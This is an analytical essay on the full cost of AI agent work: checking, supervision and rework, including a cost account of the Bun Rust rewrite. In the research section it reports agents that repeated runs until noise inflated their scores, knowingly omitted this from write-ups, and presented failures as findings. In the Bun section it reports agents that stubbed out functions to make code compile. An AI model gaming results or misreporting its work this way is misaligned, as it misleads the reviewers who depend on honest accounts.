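| Proof in Lean | A proof-checking program | Computer time, plus an expert's reading of the statement | A statement that differs from the intended one |
| Program with strong tests | The test suite | Computer time | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Professional document | An expert in the occupation | About 109 minutes in GDPval | Hidden errors, and faults on which experts disagree |
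| Research paper | An expert on the same question | Days | Failed or repeated experiments that the paper leaves out |

### What an imperfect check lets through

Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts are good, and a check passes 95% of the good attempts and 5% of the bad ones. That sounds like a reliable check. Out of 1,000 attempts:

- 100 are good, and the check passes 95 of them.
- 900 are bad, and the check passes 45 of them.
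- The user accepts 95 + 45 = 140 results, and 45/140, or about 32%, are bad.

In general, if *g* is the share of attempts that are good, and the check passes a share *u* of good attempts and *b* of bad ones, the share of accepted results that are bad is

(1 − *g*)*b* / (*gu* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

The share of accepted results that are bad depends heavily on *g*, the share of attempts that are good. With the same check, it would be 5% if half the attempts were good and 84% if one in a hundred were.

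Accepting bad results also makes the work look less expensive than it is. If each attempt costs $300 for the model, supervision and checking, the 1,000 attempts cost $300,000. That is $2,143 for each of the 140 accepted results, but $3,158 for each of the 95 good ones. If the user also loses $5,000 on each of the 45 bad results before finding and undoing it, the total rises by $225,000, and the cost per good result rises to about $5,500.

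With the same figures, a better check that halved the share of bad work getting through, from 5% to 2.5%, would prevent 22.5 bad results and save $112,500. The user could spend up to $112 more on checking each attempt and still save money.

### GDPval's costing of review and rework

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out the cost of a simple routine in which an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is

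*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*E*

where *M* is the cost of running the model, *R* is the cost of the review, *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough and *E* is the cost of having the expert do the job. On average *R* was $86 and *E* was $361. For *w*, they used how often graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's.

GPT-5 won 39% of the time, and its *M* was about 76 cents. The expected cost was therefore 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307. Comparing only *M* with *E* made GPT-5 look 474 times cheaper than an expert, but with review and rework included, it was 1.18 times cheaper.

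The expert can also try the model up to *n* times before giving up. The expected cost is then

(*M* + *R*) × (1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*)/*w* + (1 − *w*)^*n* × *E*

As *n* grows, this approaches (*M* + *R*)/*w*, the earlier cost per success with no supervision. The table shows how many times cheaper each model was than an unaided expert. A figure below 1 means using the model cost more.

| Model | Win rate | Model usage only | One try, then rework | Repeated tries |
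|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o had by far the cheapest output and was the only model that lost its user money. With these averages, trying a model pays only if *w* is above (*M* + *R*)/*E*, or about 24%, and above that threshold retrying pays too.

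These models are old, and current ones would win more often, but the formula limits what a better model can save. If GPT-5's work had been good enough every time, each task would still have cost $87, about a quarter of the expert's price. Making the model free would save only another 76 cents. To save much more, the user would need faster or fewer reviews.

The result also depends on what the user will accept. Other experts examined a sample of the tasks where the human's work had been preferred to GPT-5's, and rated about 29% of GPT-5's results as bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were either better than the human's or acceptable but weaker. A user who rejected only the bad and catastrophic work would redo about 18% of tasks instead of 61%. The expected cost would fall to about $151, which is 2.4 times cheaper than the expert.

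Rare catastrophic errors could cancel that saving. About 3% of the losing results, or nearly 2% of all results, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. If reviewers missed one in twenty of these and each missed error cost $100,000, the average loss would be about $90 per task, slightly more than the cost of the review. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula omits such losses. It also omits the review that a human's work would often need, which makes the model look worse than it should.

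METR notes in a review of ways to measure what agents can do that GDPval's costing assigns work to the model or the human by a fixed rule, which is not quite collaboration. In practice, an expert might correct a weak draft for much less than the $361 it costs to start again. An auditor who knows the average cost of these corrections can use it in place of *E*.

According to Kapoor and colleagues, published GDPval results now often come from GDPval-AA, a version in which a language model grades the work. This makes the test much cheaper to run, but the score no longer directly measures how often experts would accept the work. An experimental grader that OpenAI built for the original test agreed with human experts 66% of the time, though the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

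### Passing the tests without being usable

A software project's maintainers decide whether a change is good enough. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 patches that AI had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to judge whether a model has fixed a real software issue. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

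To see how consistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. With the same adjustment, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. The price per merged patch would therefore be about twice the price per patch that passed the tests, before adding the cost of the maintainers' time.

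The repair cost depends on why the maintainers rejected the patch. Some patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, which is usually easy to fix. Others broke something else or didn't solve the original problem.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. The agents in the study didn't get the feedback and chance to revise that human contributors normally get, and the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual tools.

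Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests taken from open-source projects are sometimes too strict because they were written for one particular solution. Such tests make an agent look more expensive than it is. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it examined, so it can't explain much of the difference between test results and maintainers' judgments.

### Research that experts rejected

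Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that has no automated check. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

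The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People patched a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had abandoned their best ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold had similar problems.

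The two runs used roughly $2,200 of model credits in total, just over a third of one run's credits and about 40% of the other's. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the same team, reports that they spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, which would cost more than $10,000 at $100 an hour. A user who only wanted to accept or reject the papers could skip most of this analysis but would still need the expert reviews.

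Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own approaches to the same questions, knew that an AI had written the papers. Blind peer review, the usual alternative, costs the developer less but is less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

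Reviewers also depend on an honest account of the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at best 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's method didn't help.

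The agents' write-ups suggested that they had succeeded, but both had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made the results look better. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them. Both also overstated how new their methods were, so the researchers had to check every result themselves.

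Repeated runs can make a check unreliable even if it is fairly reliable when used once. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement in one run, it has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten. In the earlier example, ten runs per attempt would let about 360 of the 900 bad attempts pass. Even if all 100 good ones passed too, 78% of the accepted results would be bad. A reviewer needs to know how many runs there were and can't safely rely on the write-up for that number.

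Newer models did better on Epoch AI's test, but the human method was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a partial version of that method, and its output didn't cite the source. A reviewer would have to know the literature to recognize where the method came from.

### Sending unchecked work to outsiders

A publisher can also spend less on checking by leaving it to others. Since April, Anthropic has used its models to look for security flaws in open-source software as part of Project Glasswing. By 2 November, the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, and Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of them.

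Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of the ledger by the security company VulnCheck. The ledger listed 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193.

The figure of 217 understates the number of repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's figures, found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, about 12% of the 5,087 that Anthropic counts as reported. That total includes fixes from maintainers who hadn't replied to Anthropic. The ledger also doesn't cover flaws that companies in the programme found and fixed in their own software.

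Anthropic says 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, but outside security firms reviewed only 6,376, about 17% of the total. The percentage also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. Both may be genuine, but a duplicate saves nobody any work. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows duplicates rising from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. VulnCheck suggests that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first.

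In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The new service lets maintainers request free scans and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, according to Poireault. If each report takes two hours to assess, at $100 an hour, the maintainers would do about $1 million of work that Anthropic's costs don't include.

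Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. Assuming again that each check took two hours, the 25 completed checks cost about $830 per minor flaw confirmed, though the figure may be higher or lower for other projects.

The cost of fixing an old flaw shouldn't count against the AI, because the maintainers chose to receive these reports and a real flaw needs fixing no matter who finds it. The cost of dismissing false reports should count. VulnCheck also sells security data and has an interest in criticising a rival source. But KIberblick's experience supports the case for checking findings before reporting them. It runs its own, much smaller AI search for flaws and confirms each finding first, and maintainers have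 fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

Maintainers will soon have less time for this work. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut the time between reporting a flaw and making it public from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the 30-day limit starts in January 2027. A long wait is dangerous if attackers can find the same flaws with AI, but under a shorter deadline, each false report takes up a larger share of the time maintainers have to fix real flaws.

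### Repairs need checking too

Agents can also write the fixes, but somebody has to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious, complicated security flaws under varying conditions. Both models rarely blocked every known line of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

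The study shows why an auditor shouldn't price a repair as a single model run. If each attempt costs $5 for the model and $200 for an engineer's check, and one in four works, a successful repair costs $820 on average. It would be cheaper to have an engineer do it by hand for $600. The six flaws in the study were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often agents succeed at ordinary repairs, and the researchers work for 1Password, which sells security software.

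### How much AI reviewers can save

Many of these costs would fall if AI could do the checking, as in the Bun project's adversarial AI review. Suppose an AI reviewer is as accurate as the check in the earlier example. An expert would then review only the 140 results it passed instead of all 1,000. At GDPval's $86 a review, that would cut the expert's bill from $86,000 to about $12,000. If the expert's check is just as accurate and its mistakes are independent of the AI's, it would remove most of the remaining bad results and a few good ones, leaving about 90 good results and two bad ones.

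AI reviewers are already useful for faults that are easy to see. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. This removed stray black squares that had appeared in over half its PDFs and cut the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. That share remained high even though the model now nearly always inspected its files.

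The AI reviews of the two research papers also found deeper problems. They raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, including hand-picked examples and broad conclusions from a few experiments. But the reviews listed these next to many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

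The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. This matches the experts' judgment, but Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything. The experiment gives some evidence about *b* in the earlier formula, but none about *u*.

A reviewer based on the same model as the author may also miss the same errors, as Liu's example of an error that survived 12 rounds of AI review suggests. The second check in the calculation above removed nearly all the bad results because its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If the second check couldn't detect the mistakes in half of the 45 bad results that pass the first, about 24 of the 114 accepted results would be bad, or 21%. If it missed exactly the same mistakes as the first, 32% of accepted results would still be bad.

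Generating more candidates doesn't solve this problem either. METR cites 2024 research that found that, without an automatic verifier, common methods of choosing the best answer stop improving after several hundred samples. The correct answer may be among the samples, but these methods can't identify it.

Reviewers miss some problems because they see only part of the record. An AI that reads only the finished paper can't tell that the agent repeated a run until the result looked good. With the full logs, it could search for repeated runs at little cost, and a person could check the ones it found.

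The simplest way for an auditor to test a reviewer is to have an expert check a random sample of the results it accepted. At $86 each, 50 checks would cost $4,300. If the expert rejects 16 of the 50 results, about a third of the accepted work is probably bad. The auditor should also sample the rejected results, since a reviewer that rejects most good work can make an agent look much more expensive than it is.

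## A full account of one project: the Bun rewrite

Bun is a tool for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to convert its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. He said the model usage cost about $165,000 and described the rest of the work in enough detail for an outsider to attempt a full account.

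Sumner wanted to stop a steady stream of memory bugs. Zig programmers have to write code to free memory, and Bun's code sometimes freed memory twice, used it after freeing it or never freed it. Rust normally frees memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes a deliberately literal conversion that kept the old structure and behaviour and left tidying for later.

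Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He discloses this at the start of the post, which also advertises his employer's product. Outsiders can check the code, the commits and the test results, but they have to rely on his report for the token counts.

This section estimates the cost of the version that Sumner merged into Bun's main code on 14 May. It passed the whole existing test suite on six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests skipped or deleted. At that point Sumner was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not to release it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since 17 June. When Sumner published the post on 8 July, Bun's other users could get the Rust version only as a preview.

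### Eleven days of work

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then went through the codebase to work out how long each piece of data stays in use, information that Rust's compiler requires. Two reviewing agents checked each answer, and Sumner read over the results. As a trial, agents converted three of the 1,448 files.

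The full run went wrong within about two minutes. Agents sharing a folder used version-control commands that could hide or erase each other's work, so Sumner had Claude ban those commands. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Some of Bun's tests deliberately exhaust a computer's resources, and they crashed the machine several times.

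Sumner ran about 50 workflows in all. In a typical one, an agent wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

The first draft took little of this time. The hourly record of commits shows that the agents added about 758,000 lines between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 4 May, equal to three-quarters of the million or so in the final merge. None of this code worked yet. Over the next ten days, the agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then crashes at start-up, then 972 failing test files. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the commits by kiriz, describes separate repair campaigns for benchmarks, unreliable tests and differences from the original program.

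The token counts are consistent with this. At roughly 12 tokens per line, the merged code is about 12 million tokens, less than 2% of the 690 million that the agents wrote. The rest was reasoning, reviews, and code that other agents later replaced.

### The account, line by line

The account prices human time at $150 an hour, above the $100 assumed for other projects, because few engineers know a codebase like this one well.

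| Item | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage before the merge | $165,000 | Published |
| Three hours preparing the porting guide | $450 | Hours published, wage estimated |
| Reading the guides and reorganising the Zig code beforehand | – | Unknown |
| Supervision, 88 to 176 hours | $13,200–$26,400 | Estimated |
| Machines for the agents and the tests | $12,000 | Estimated |
| Existing test suite | $0 to Bun, perhaps $1.5 million to replace | Estimated |
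| Model usage after the merge | – | Unknown |
| Human review and repair after the merge | – | Unknown |
| Similar projects that Anthropic tried and dropped | – | Unknown |

Leaving out the cost of replacing the tests, the priced items total between $191,000 and $204,000.

The published bill matches the published token counts. Before the merge, the agents used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens at $10 per million ($59,000), 72 billion cached input tokens at $1 per million ($72,000) and 690 million output tokens at $50 per million ($34,500), for a total of $165,500. Without the discount for cached text, the same work would have cost about $814,000. At Claude Fable 5.2's lower list prices, with the same proportional discount, it would cost about $132,000.

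Sumner's figure covers usage up to the merge, so it should include the false starts and the reviewing agents as well as the code that was kept. That makes the figure much more complete than the price of a single successful run. It probably includes the three-file trial too, though Sumner doesn't say so.

Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, reading their output and having Claude change the instructions when something went wrong, but he doesn't say how many hours this took. It would be 88 hours at eight hours a day, or 176 at 16 hours a day. Even 176 hours of his time would cost only a sixth as much as the model usage. In Schwartz's physics project, human time cost about 15 times as much as the tokens, but Bun's tests did much of the checking that Schwartz had to do himself.

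Sumner doesn't say what the machines cost either. A complete run of Bun's tests is split into 142 parts, and 135 builds ran at least some of those parts. If every build had run every part for half an hour on a machine costing $1 an hour, testing would have cost about $9,600. Renting one large computer for the agents at $10 an hour for 11 days adds about $2,600. Both hourly prices are guesses, but tripling them would add only about $24,000.

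The general scaffold was Claude Code, an existing product. Sumner says he would have had to write his own without it. Any other customer could use it too, so it isn't a hidden cost of this project.

### What the test suite was worth

On Linux, Bun's suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. If each test took a person ten minutes to write, replacing them all would take about 10,100 hours and cost $1.5 million, nine times the model bill. Agents could now write many of them for much less, especially if they could run the old program to get the correct results.

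A human team would have used the same tests, so the tests don't affect a comparison between agents and engineers on this project. But $165,000 is a poor guide to the cost of converting a program with few tests.

Even this suite missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and says all have been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig code updated part of Bun's development server inside a check that runs in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent runs only in versions built for debugging, so the update was missing from the version that users run, and some projects stopped refreshing properly when their files changed.

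In another case, an agent left a placeholder value in the code, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. The placeholder cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. Neither the tests nor the reviewing agents stopped it, although the comment described the problem.

### Work after the merge

The largest unknown costs are those after 14 May. By 8 July, the team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review and dealt with the findings. It had also set up constant fuzzing, in which a program feeds Bun's parsers huge numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes. The fuzzing had led to around 15 fixes, which agents wrote and people reviewed. About 4% of the Rust code was still in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler can't fully check memory use. Sumner expects that share to fall as the team reworks the code.

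Model usage before the merge averaged $15,000 a day. If it continued at a tenth of that rate for the 55 days until Sumner's post, it would add about $83,000. One engineer working full-time for eight weeks would add $48,000. Together, these additions would raise the cost of model usage and human time from about $185,000 to $316,000.

Only some of this is a cost of using agents. Three engineers converting half a million lines by hand would also have broken things and wanted a security review, and fuzzing would have been useful even if Bun had stayed in Zig. An auditor should count repairing the 19 regressions, along with any clean-up that a careful human conversion would not have needed.

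### Compared with three engineers for a year

Sumner thinks the conversion would have taken three engineers with full knowledge of the code about a year. At $150 an hour and 2,000 hours each, that is $900,000. Model usage and supervision before the merge come to $178,200–$191,400, or 20–21% of the estimate for the human team. The comparison excludes the cost of machines because a human team would also have needed them.

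The missing costs could change this percentage considerably. It would be 35% under the assumptions above about work after the merge. But for the two routes to cost the same, the missing costs would have to total about $715,000. If that were all human time, it would cover nearly 4,800 hours, or 15 people working full-time from the merge until Sumner's post. Nothing in the post suggests work on that scale, so the agents were very probably cheaper.

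The human estimate affects the result more than any of the missing items. If one engineer could have done the job in a year, the agents' share would be around 60%. If everyone's time cost $100 an hour, it would be about 30%. METR's trial is also a reason to be cautious about such estimates, especially as nobody did this work by hand.

Still, Sumner's estimate looks more likely to be too low than too high. It implies that each engineer would convert 89 lines an hour, including testing and debugging, which is fast even for a literal translation. Sumner has some basis for judging this, since he began Bun by porting another JavaScript tool line by line from Go to Zig, without AI, and wrote Bun's whole first version in a year.

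The comparison also assumes the attempt succeeds. Sumner at first didn't expect the experiment to work and planned to give it a week. On these figures, if someone tries the agents once and hires the three engineers only if the agents fail, the attempt saves money on average when its chance of success is above about 21%. This assumes a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, although a user might notice the failure early and stop.

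One project can't establish that chance, but some evidence suggests that Bun was not a fluke. In a guide to large migrations, Anthropic reports that individual developers there converted ten packages in a month, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of lines. Mike Krieger, for example, used hundreds of agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. But we can't calculate a success rate from the ten completed migrations without knowing how many migrations developers started.

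Sumner also worked at Anthropic, whose employees, as Willison (2026) remarks, don't have to pay for their tokens. He could let an experiment run up a $165,000 bill, whereas an outside company might have stopped after the three-file trial. In May, outside companies could not buy the model, and access remained uncertain even after its release. Gergely Orosz recalls in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls had made Fable unavailable when he met Sumner in San Francisco. List price is a fair estimate of what an outsider would pay for the same tokens today, but not of what the project cost Anthropic.

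### If the alternative was no rewrite

Sumner says the team would never have done the conversion by hand, because it would have meant a year without new features or bug fixes. The realistic alternative was "to do nothing and keep fixing the bugs". Before the experiment, the plan was to stay with Zig and reduce memory bugs through stricter coding rules and some home-made safety features.

The rewrite therefore added about $185,000 to Bun's spending at list price, plus whatever came after the merge. It didn't save $700,000 or replace 6,000 hours of work, because Bun wouldn't otherwise have paid three engineers to do it. The $900,000 is also a poor measure of the rewrite's value, since the team had already decided that it wasn't worth that much money and a year's delay.

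A better test is whether the rewrite was worth more than it cost. Version 1.4.0, the first in Rust, fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. If those fixes were the only benefit, each would have cost about $1,450 before the merge, or roughly ten hours of an engineer's time. The new version also runs 2–5% faster in Sumner's benchmarks and is about 20% smaller on Linux and Windows. In one test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6.

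Some of these gains came from later work, and the team might have achieved some in Zig. It had tried a Zig fix for the memory leak behind that last result, but abandoned it because it was hard to be confident the fix was safe. The Rust compiler should also prevent future bugs, a benefit that would grow with each year of Bun's development. The rewrite was probably worth the money for software this widely used. For a program with the same bugs but only a few hundred users, $185,000 would be hard to justify, even if human developers would have charged five times as much.

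### GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot agent

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent had a similar headline cost, but people did more of the supporting work. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, also says the project was unaffordable before agents. Over about three and a half months, agents wrote most of more than 800,000 lines of Rust to replace the existing TypeScript. Toub puts the cost at about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of Toub's own time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). At $150 an hour, that time would cost another $18,000. GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the project, rather than switching all at once as Bun did. It promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", but teammates reviewed the changes and built the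 connections to other programming languages (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*), and also helped with builds (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 batches of changes, or over 6,000 lines each. If a colleague spent four hours reviewing each batch, the reviews would cost $77,000 at the same hourly rate, over four times as much as Toub's time. Toub estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents, so the saving was probably large, but its size depends on how many people that team would have had.

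### A short reporting form

Sumner's post is more informative than most, but anyone estimating the project's cost still has to guess how many hours people worked and what was spent after the merge. A short form with the eight items below would have captured both. The first five follow recommendations that Kapoor and colleagues made alongside their iPhone app experiment. The last three cover costs that are easy to overlook in a project like Bun.

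| Item | What the publisher reports | What Sumner's post provides |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted interventions | What people may do during the run, then who did what, why and for how long | A description of the supervision, without hours |
| Trial runs | How many there were, what they cost and what changed afterwards | A description of one trial, without its cost |
| All attempts | Every failed, abandoned and successful attempt, and how many similar projects the team started | The false starts within this project |
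| Cost | Tokens by type, prices, dates covered, machines and paid hours | Tokens and their total price |
| Logs | Agents' transcripts, code changes and test results | Code changes and test results |
| Delivered version | The exact version, how the team checked it and its known faults | All three |
| Inherited work | Existing tests, reference programs and designs | The size of the test suite and the original program |
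| Later work | Hours and model usage for repairs up to a fixed date, such as 90 days after acceptance | A list of the work, without hours or cost |

The publisher should list the permitted interventions before the run starts. Otherwise a team that steps in to rescue an agent can decide afterwards that the rescue was planned.

Most of the other entries come from records that companies already keep, such as bills and version-control history. Human hours are the exception, but a supervisor can note them in a minute or two at the end of each day. Full transcripts may contain customer data, passwords or details of unfixed security flaws. A publisher could remove these or let an outside auditor read the originals, and say which it did.

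Where the publisher has no figure, the form should say "unknown" or give a range with the assumption behind it, because readers tend to treat a blank as zero. Sumner could have added one line that said "Supervision: 8 to 16 hours a day for 11 days, not recorded."

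## How wrong costs distort forecasts of automation

Gaps like those that leave Bun's total uncertain can shift a forecast of automation by years. A simple way to predict when AI will take over a task is to start with what the AI work costs today, assume that the price will keep falling, and calculate when it will drop below what a person charges. A showcase's headline cost is often the wrong starting figure for this calculation.

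### How a wrong cost becomes a wrong date

Suppose AI does a task for *C* dollars, a person charges *P*, and the AI's cost falls by a factor *f* every year. After *t* years the AI costs *C*/*f*^*t*, so it becomes cheaper than the person after ln(*C*/*P*)/ln *f* years. If the full cost is *k* times the headline cost, the true wait is longer by

ln *k* / ln *f*

years. With a full cost of ten times the headline and prices that fall tenfold a year, AI undercuts people one year later than forecast. If prices fall only threefold a year, the delay is 2.1 years. Smaller errors matter less. Missing half the cost (*k* = 2) delays the date by less than four months in the first case and about eight in the second.

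The full delay applies only if even the headline cost of AI is higher than a person's. Suppose the headline cost is $50, the full cost is $500 and a person charges $200. A forecaster using the headline cost would think AI is already cheaper, but if AI costs fall threefold a year, AI will take ten months to match the person's price. If the full cost were $100, the headline cost would be only half of it, but AI would still be cheaper today.

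### The part that doesn't get cheaper

The formula above assumes that the whole cost falls at the same rate. Model usage has become cheaper very quickly, but the wages of the people who supervise and check it have not. If model usage costs *m* today and the human part stays at *s* dollars, AI becomes cheaper than a person after

ln(*m*/(*P* − *s*)) / ln *f*

years, provided *s* is less than *P*. The table uses $2,000 of model usage and a person who charges $200.

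| Human supervision per task | Wait if model usage gets 3 times cheaper a year | Wait if it gets 10 times cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2.1 years | 1.0 years |
| $50 | 2.4 years | 1.1 years |
| $100 | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| $190 | 4.8 years | 2.3 years |
| $200 or more | Never | Never |

Increasing supervision costs from $50 to $190 raises today's total by only 7%, from $2,050 to $2,190, but doubles the wait until AI is cheaper. An auditor could easily miss $140 in an account of that size, particularly if nobody logged hours. As model usage gets cheaper, supervision makes up a larger share of the total and eventually determines whether AI is cheaper at all.

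Failed attempts raise this floor. If each attempt needs $100 of supervision and half of them fail, supervision costs $200 per success, and AI never becomes cheaper than the person in the example. But OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks between March and October. If each attempt cost the same, that would halve the cost per success, including supervision.

The cost of supervising each attempt can also fall as models improve. Suppose it starts at $300, more than the person charges, but falls by 30% a year while model usage gets three times cheaper. AI then becomes cheaper than the person after 2.8 years. A forecast that AI will never be cheaper is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that people will keep spending the same time on each task. Forecasters need trends for both the cost of model usage and the number of human hours, but the trend in hours is much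 harder to find because so few publishers report them.

In some projects, human oversight already accounts for most of the cost. In Schwartz's physics calculation, a tenfold cut in token prices would have reduced the total cost by less than 6%.

### Which price is falling?

The delay also depends on *f*, and published figures for it vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The simplest measure is the price of a token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) combined price records from 2020 to 2026 and found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier.

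Token prices are a poor measure of what a result costs, because newer models may need fewer tokens for the same work or use many more to do harder work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell about threefold.

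In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead measured the cost of reaching a fixed score. They multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest available prices between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that offered the best value at the time, the cost fell by a factor of five to twelve a year. Epoch AI's rough estimate is similar, at a factor of five to ten a year.

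Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The table shows the delay each trend implies when the full cost is ten times the headline cost.

| What the trend measures | Yearly fall in price | Delay when *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing performance of AI chips | 1.5 times | 5.8 years |
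| Tokens from mid-priced models | 1.6 times | 5.2 years |
| Tokens from the cheapest models | 1.9 times | 3.7 years |
| A fixed score on software tasks | 4.7 times | 1.5 years |
| A fixed score on science questions | 5.3 times | 1.4 years |
| A fixed score on competition mathematics | 11.7 times | 0.9 years |

The last three rows are closest to what a forecaster needs, but the estimate for software, the subject of most showcases, is very uncertain. It comes from 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold yearly fall in price to a yearly rise of almost half. Gundlach and colleagues say the data are consistent with no progress, but other evidence makes that unlikely. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the cost of a fixed score on the Aider coding benchmark fell from $186.50 to $4.80 in eight months.

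Such rates may not last. Earlier research by Epoch AI, with data up to early 2025, found that the cost of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, but the fastest falls came in the most recent year of data. Epoch AI now considers those figures imperfect evidence because they ignore the extra tokens that reasoning models use. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of a high score on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of a low score fell only 1.7-fold. A forecaster who applies the rate for a new ability over five years could be far too optimistic.

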